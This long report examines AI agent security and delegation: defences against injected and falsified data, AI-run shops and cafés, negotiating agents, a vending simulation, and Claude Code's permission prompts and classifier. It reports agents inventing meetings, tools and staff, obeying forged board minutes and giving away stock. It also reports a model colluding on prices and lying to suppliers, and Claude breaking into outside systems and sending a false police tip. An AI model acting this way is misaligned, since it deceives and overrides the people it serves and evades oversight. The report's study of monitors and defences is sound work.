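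AgentDojo's attackers mostly give orders, the kind of attack CaMeL handles best. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data, like the changed address in the notes. Without a defence, 49.1% succeeded. Separating the two models reduced this to 25.0%, and adding labels and policies reduced it only to 23.1%, because the software dropped the labels when the reading model extracted a value. A stricter mode, which also tracked indirect influences on the data, stopped all the attacks. The design can work against falsified data, but only if the labels stay attached to the data throughout and the policies are complete.

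Even careful labelling can miss a leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that changes a public value only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is low, CaMeL labels the changed value as secret. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the value keeps its public label, even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low.

### The objections to strict designs

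The planning model cannot plan steps that appear only in text it has not seen. If a user writes "do what Bob asks in his email", the necessary actions are in the untrusted email, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that dividing the models does not solve such tasks. The user can read the email and turn it into a request, which is reasonable for one message, but doing this for fifty messages defeats the purpose of delegating them.

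Policy checks reduce the number of completed tasks further. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on. They argue that tracking data doesn't have to cause this loss. They built an agent on a different foundation, with computer-checked proofs that its labels work. It lets programs decide when to isolate untrusted text instead of imposing one fixed division. With checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without them, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

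A check that blocks a message at the last step wastes the work done before it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan, written as a program, before it runs. If the plan would send a message to an address taken from a public channel, and the policy forbids untrusted recipients, the software rejects the plan and sends the reason to the planning model, which can then try another. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it allows for paths through the program that would never occur.

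Willison worries most that users have to write and maintain policies, and answer questions when the policies do not settle a case. People approve requests out of habit and make mistakes when they are tired. He notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

Labels can at least make the questions rarer and easier to answer. If an assistant sends 40 messages a day and 36 go to known contacts who may read the contents, the user has to confirm only four under a policy based on labels, rather than all 40. The interpreter can also show the user the reason for a question, such as an address that came from the meeting notes and is not among their contacts, so they know what to check. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults so that users don't have to write the policies themselves, and an employer could set many of those defaults for its staff.

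A company can also reserve the strict design for work that needs it. An assistant that summarises public web pages has no private data to leak, so it can use an ordinary loop. A slower assistant that sometimes asks a question is easier to accept when an employee wants to send a contract to an address found in an email.

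## A shop run by Claude: delegating a business for weeks

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius had to order stock, set prices and answer customers, and each decision affected the money and goods available for later ones. Customers could often get a discount just by asking, while the sender of the EchoLeak email had to disguise the instructions in it.

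### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions. According to these instructions, the agent owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions also included its starting balance, but the published version has a placeholder instead of the amount.

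The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. When it wrote to wholesalers, Andon Labs replied in their place without telling the agent. The agent could keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

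The agent found suppliers quickly, started taking pre-orders when a customer suggested it, and refused to order harmful goods. But the shop lost money. The steepest loss began when an employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid.

The agent also gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and gave some goods away. Anthropic's employees got 25% off. If a drink cost the shop $2 and sold for $3, that discount would lower the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop would have to sell four times as many drinks to earn the same. One employee pointed out that Anthropic's employees made up 99% of the customers. The agent agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was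 offering them again within days.

The agent also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When corrected, it threatened to find another restocking service and wrote that it had signed its contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it was a language model, it emailed Anthropic's security staff several times. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security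 had explained everything as an April Fool's joke. After that, it went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what triggered this. The agent had noticed that parts of its situation were not as described, such as messages arriving through Slack instead of email, but that does little to explain why it said it would wear a blazer. Whatever the cause, the agent had recorded an invented meeting in the notes it used to remember its business.

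### What caused the mistakes

Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. Much of the evidence for this comes from Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs had tried six models, and the machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

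The agents gave discounts even after explicit instructions not to. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a happy hour in which $50 of store credit cost $1. A customer asked to buy a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 in credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

Even the agents' false statements mostly gave people something they had asked for. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, and when an employee asked for the tool's name and inputs, it made those up too. Another agent claimed that a team of specialists set its prices. When someone asked for their names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none to give, then made up four.

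Eagerness to please can't explain why the agent didn't accept the Irn-Bru offer, though, because accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit. The agent seems not to have noticed the opportunity.

Weak record-keeping accounts for some of the other failures. It could explain why the discount codes returned, and Andon Labs found that agents sometimes gave customers false information because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window. But forgetting does not explain the happy hour, because the agent had stated the price and the amount of credit in the same conversation.

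A third possible cause is that nobody had made clear whose interests came first. This is only partly true of Claudius, whose instructions were to make a profit. But the published instructions do not explain who may change the shop's rules, and customers took advantage of similar gaps elsewhere. One agent created a board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as its chairman.

Clearer priorities would probably help, since Andon Labs found that agents returned to their profit goal when reminded of it. The happy hour ended after someone asked whether the shop could afford it. The agent then calculated that it had promised about $493,000 worth of goods for $40 and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It was evidently able to calculate this, but had not done so while customers were asking for bargains.

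The evidence is therefore strongest for obligingness as a cause of the losses. It appeared in every agent Andon Labs ran and persisted despite direct orders. Poor records made it worse. Unclear priorities matter most when someone claims the authority to change the rules. Running the same shop with a model trained to be less accommodating would be a better test, but nobody has done this. The losses also came from unusual customers, employees of AI companies who tried to trick the agents several times a day.

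### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic counts required procedures among the most effective changes. The agent now had to research a new product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but more realistic ones. Better tools supported this procedure. The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for an item, a customer database kept track of orders, and payment links let the agent collect money before it bought anything.

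A second agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods, also succeeded. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs.

The supervising agent was less useful. Anthropic named it Seymour Cash, made it chief executive, and had it set sales targets and rule on financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved 89% of requests to treat customers leniently. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue in another way. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of the supervisor.

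Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic revised the models, tools and instructions as it went along, and its employees were also growing tired of haggling.

The agents were still easy to lead into mistakes in situations the procedures did not cover. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Looking up the price of onions would not have revealed the legal problem. A rule that sends any unfamiliar kind of contract to a person would have caught it, but only if the agent recognised that the contract was unfamiliar. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When employees voted on a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that one of them, Mihir, had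 been elected to the job.

### Forged minutes at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the test in an account carried by To Vima. The first version followed its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it, but stopped doing so after nearly 70 joined. One reporter persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all. Another falsely told it that charging for goods broke a company rule, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

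The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent, resisted for a while. Then the reporter who had argued about the Soviet Union produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the supervising agent, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

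The agent had no way to check the minutes, and would have had none even with an empty context window. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals, and that may have contributed. A human shopkeeper would have telephoned the owner. An agent needs a similar way to confirm rule changes, such as a settings page that only the owner can edit, and an instruction to treat any rule change that arrives another way as unconfirmed.

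Software checks could have prevented some of the losses without improving the agent's judgement. The sellers in Kasbah, the Media Lab's market for second-hand goods, could not go below their owners' lowest price, and a checkout could likewise refuse any sale below cost. A person would then have to approve selling sandwiches below cost on their last day. Andon Labs already required a person to approve purchases, which stopped one fraud in which people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each.

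In 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked a later Andon Labs agent to obtain supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). It refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that claimed official approval. This looks like an improvement on the *Journal*'s agent, which had offered to buy stun guns. However, a forged letter about free snacks would have been a better test of whether the agent now checked people's authority, because a model may refuse illegal goods no matter who authorises them.

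The agent still kept poor records. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, acknowledged that the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. He also told *Fortune* that he doubted humans could now do much better than the agent running Anthropic's machine, but he gave no figures and his company has a commercial interest in the claim.

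### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs went on to larger businesses. In San Francisco, it gave $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a boutique with many candles and no price tags. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had made sales but no profit by August.

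The dismissal in that title shows how forgetting and leniency can combine. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. The company employs the staff directly on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone.

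An agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, ran a café in Stockholm. It arranged permits and hired baristas, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. An Andon Labs employee explains in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that the agent forgot earlier orders once they left its context window. That accounts for duplicate orders, but not for the 120 eggs it bought for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

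The café took $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. In November it was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the charge for running the model often equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, and no comparable café nearby had a human manager, so we can't tell from these results how much of the loss was the agent's fault.

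### Agents bargaining for employees

A shopkeeping agent deals with customers whose interests conflict with its owner's. In December 2025 Anthropic tried giving everyone in a market their own agent. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the week-long trial, in which 69 employees bought and sold personal belongings. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Afterwards the employees exchanged the goods.

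The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, and one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This let Anthropic compare how different agents performed with the same people and goods.

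| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is even | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The employees' bargaining instructions mattered much less. Those who asked for aggressive negotiation did not sell more or pay less for what they bought, and they received higher prices almost entirely because their initial asking prices were higher.

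### Whether people noticed a worse deal

Before revealing which model had acted for whom, Anthropic asked employees to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

With only 28 people, the test could have missed a modest preference for the better agent, so it does not prove that nobody noticed. The employees may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. In the real market, each person took part in five to six deals on average, so losing $2.50 on each would total roughly $13.

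But the survey made the difference easier to notice, because employees could see all four outcomes side by side. Someone who delegates a sale ordinarily sees only one. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may be pleased, and has no reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has served its user well. A company offering such agents could rerun some negotiations with a stronger model, using simulated money, and report the difference to the user.

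### The simulated shop

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business. The later version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to slides from AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests listed.

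In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines in a version of the simulation where they could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2, though that version has no rival machines.

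The winner used very different methods from Claudius. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It lied to suppliers about having better offers and ignored complaints that called for refunds. It also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Claudius gave away its owner's money to please customers, while Opus 5 made money for its owner at the expense of nearly everyone else. Newer training may explain some of this difference, as may the absence of real people pleading for discounts. Either way, telling an agent more firmly to pursue profit is a risky way to make it less obliging. The owner of a real shop could be taken to court if the agent fixed prices with competitors, so the agent also needs to know what it must not do for profit. Newer models have not improved steadily in this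 respect. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs judged Claude Opus 4.8 better behaved than its predecessors, but found that the later Claude Fable 5 had slipped back towards the older models' behaviour.

A simulation allows comparisons that were not possible in Project Vend, because every model faces the same conditions and can run the business several times. Its designers included late deliveries and refund demands, but they could only include difficulties they thought of. Real customers and a real kitchen produced others, such as forged board minutes, an illegal onion contract and eggs that nobody could cook. Real shops also had people who could catch a mistake, such as the employee who knew about the onion law.

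The simulation may also exaggerate misconduct if models treat it as a game. Five days before Andon Labs published the Opus 5 results, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. According to TechFeed, Petersson responds that nobody has established that models can tell a simulated business from a real one as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

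## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how much people approve and what can replace asking

Andon Labs had a person approve what its shopkeeping agents bought. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly required the user's approval by default before it edited a file or ran most commands. Users approved at least 93% of these requests. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, 86% approved it. In August 2026, Anthropic began changing the default to a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and the user sees few prompts.

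### What runs freely and what needs permission

A permission mode determines what Claude Code does without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
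| Plan | Reading, and commands the second model approves; no edits until the user accepts a plan | Exploring before changing anything |
| Auto | Everything the second model does not block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines |

Suppose a user in Manual mode asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude can read the relevant files without approval, but the harness prompts the user before Claude edits a file and may prompt again before Claude runs the test. The user can approve once or turn off future prompts for that kind of command.

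Users can also write rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for particular actions, much as the MIT assistants let their users set a do-it threshold for each kind of action. A deny rule applies in every mode, even Bypass. Anthropic says that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

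The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers check each step and rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Experienced users watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting give this some support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is hard to do without following the work.

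The same figures also fit growing complacency, since people may stop looking for harmful actions after hundreds of harmless sessions. Someone who has switched off the prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without checking any commands.

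Both interpretations can be true of the same person, who may notice that Claude has misunderstood the task and still miss a bad command among two hundred good ones. Anthropic can't separate the two using interruption rates alone, because those rates don't include what users failed to stop.

Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held for a coding agent and its harness could reliably recognise those calls, the harness could ask permission for about eight calls in every thousand and let the rest run. But Claude judged each call separately, and a long series of edits could be hard to untangle even if the user could have undone each one when it was made.

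### Why a habitual "yes" protects little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The rate alone doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If three requests in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, but so would someone who refused three at random. Telling the two apart requires checking how they respond to requests known to be harmful.

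In a test with 1,053 people, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of these people, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

If ten of 10,000 requests were dangerous, reviewers who caught 13.6% would stop one or two of them. Answering all 10,000 prompts at five seconds each would take nearly 14 hours.

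The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. The 13.6% may not apply to everyday work, but the low stakes do not explain why people became less careful as a session went on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, also regards this habit, known as approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability.

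Asking less often can therefore be safer. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are dangerous. If the harness asks about all 1,000 and the user catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the user stops an average of 0.5. If it asks about only 20, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the user catches 17% of those eight, the user stops about 1.4. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of a tiring reviewer, though it did not test the model on people.

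The content of a prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script's effects depend on code that the prompt does not show.

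People seem to push back more when they can judge what they are reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, but it does not measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan that only needs improvement.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language permission prompts on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They may have done better than Anthropic's testers because the descriptions were clear and there were only 18 prompts.

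Another group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The comparison was not fully random, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group that set rules.

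Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these may only reflect fatigue. They also want prompts to show whether an action is reversible, and to let users reject a whole approach instead of one action. Rejecting the approach would help when an agent responds to a refusal by trying another way to get the same unwanted result.

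### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Psychologists knew about this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft where engineers had automated the routine work and left people to watch for faults. The engineers installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, yet they expected the operator to check it. The computer also considered more factors and decided faster than anyone could follow, so the operator could judge only whether the results seemed acceptable.

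Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can likewise start clicking "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

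Operators also need to know what has been happening. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A developer who returns to a prompt after the agent has worked alone for 40 minutes has had no such preparation, and may know what the command does without knowing why the agent proposed it.

People also gradually lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most investment in training. Similarly, someone whose coding agent fails once a month gets little practice in noticing failures.

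The comparison has limits because a coding agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait at a prompt while its user thinks. The agent's users have the time that Bainbridge's operators often lacked, although the approval figures suggest that they seldom use it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to today's agents and argue that supervising them weakens the abilities needed to do it. Some of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so their case for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than their case for declining attention within a session. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions.

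Their remedies include breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving. They would also remove output targets, such as the one that doubled pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Revealing each planted error right after the review might reduce that problem, but the tests would still take reviewers' time.

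### A second model in place of the user

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by late November it was the starting mode on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the editor VS Code. When Claude requests an action, the harness proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It runs searches and most file reads immediately. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those afterwards.
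2. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a second model, called the classifier.
3. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If that decision is to block, the classifier examines the same information again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.
5. If the answer is still to block, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

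The classifier checks whether the user has authorised an action, which is a narrower test than whether the action would help with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and Claude prepares to delete branches from a shared server. The deletion is related to the request, but the classifier blocks it because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked Claude when it chose a role with full control of the account.

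The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so that it evaluates the actions without Claude's justifications for them. If the user says "don't push", it blocks attempts to send code to a shared repository until the user lifts the restriction. But it finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and compaction can remove the restriction from the conversation, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must not happen.

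Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask for clarification, although Anthropic's own research described such pauses as an important kind of oversight. In that February study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A classifier can block an unauthorised deletion, but it was not designed to detect that Claude is writing the wrong report.

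### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

In March, Anthropic published two error rates for the complete process. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of dangerous actions in a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

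The practical effect depends on how many actions are dangerous. If ten in 10,000 are, then

missed = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

rightly blocked = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

wrongly blocked = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

About five of every six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are usually minor because Claude only has to try again, whereas a missed action could destroy a database. The quick decision alone would miss 0.7 dangerous actions but wrongly block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the slower check would avoid about 800 of those needless blocks but let through one more dangerous action.

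| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Missed | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

Auto mode is a large improvement over running everything unchecked. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

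Most people do not read that carefully. In August, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so also asking them to approve each action would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

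OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar checkers. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested all three products on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. As its title indicates, such checks improve when the limits of the user's permission are explicit. A user can help by naming the branches to delete instead of asking for a general clean-up.

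### How much autonomy to allow

Even with better checks, people still have to decide how much to delegate. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish five levels of autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second the model chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

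They argue that risk rises as people give up control. Errors compound over more steps, and an agent that can write its own code may cause security breaches its developers did not foresee. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these harms. As a warning, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

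Some supporters of full autonomy expect it to compensate for human error. Others see it as part of artificial general intelligence, which they hope will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that even such a system should remain under some human control.

A more practical difficulty is deciding which agents count as fully autonomous. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the highest of the paper's five levels. But the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to one folder without network access has strict constraints. The argument is therefore strongest against removing constraints, and it does not rule out agents that write code within them.

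Risk also depends on the task. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate groups of actions for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. These scores do not refute the 2025 paper, because more autonomy could still make either task riskier. But a single limit on autonomy for all tasks would restrict sending reminders before it restricted retrieving medical records.

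Several researchers have proposed graded levels of autonomy instead of one limit. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a deployment choice separate from capability, so a company can use a very capable model and still let it only draft emails. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores agents by inspecting the code that runs them for their possible impact and the oversight the code provides for. This avoids the expense and danger of running the agent to test it, but someone inspecting the code can tell only that the program asks for approval, not whether anyone reads the request.

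Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the related criticism that such schemes describe the user's changing role but leave out the mental effort it demands. A user who approves 200 commands without reading them counts as an approver in such a scheme but exercises little control.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company benefits from selling agents that run with fewer interruptions, but the evidence on habitual approval supports its objection. However, monitoring can't stop damage that happens too fast for anyone to intervene, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

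The level of autonomy can therefore vary by action within a single task. An agent might edit files in its project freely and need the classifier's approval to run commands, but have no credentials for the production database. The user would see few permission prompts, and carelessly approving one could not give the agent access to the database.

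## Claude's unintended actions on live systems in 2026

Blocking an agent's access to a system protects that system only if the block is actually in place. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests the company had thought were offline. In October it reported milder cases from other tests and from its own use of Claude, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Nobody had intended these actions, and the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

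### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

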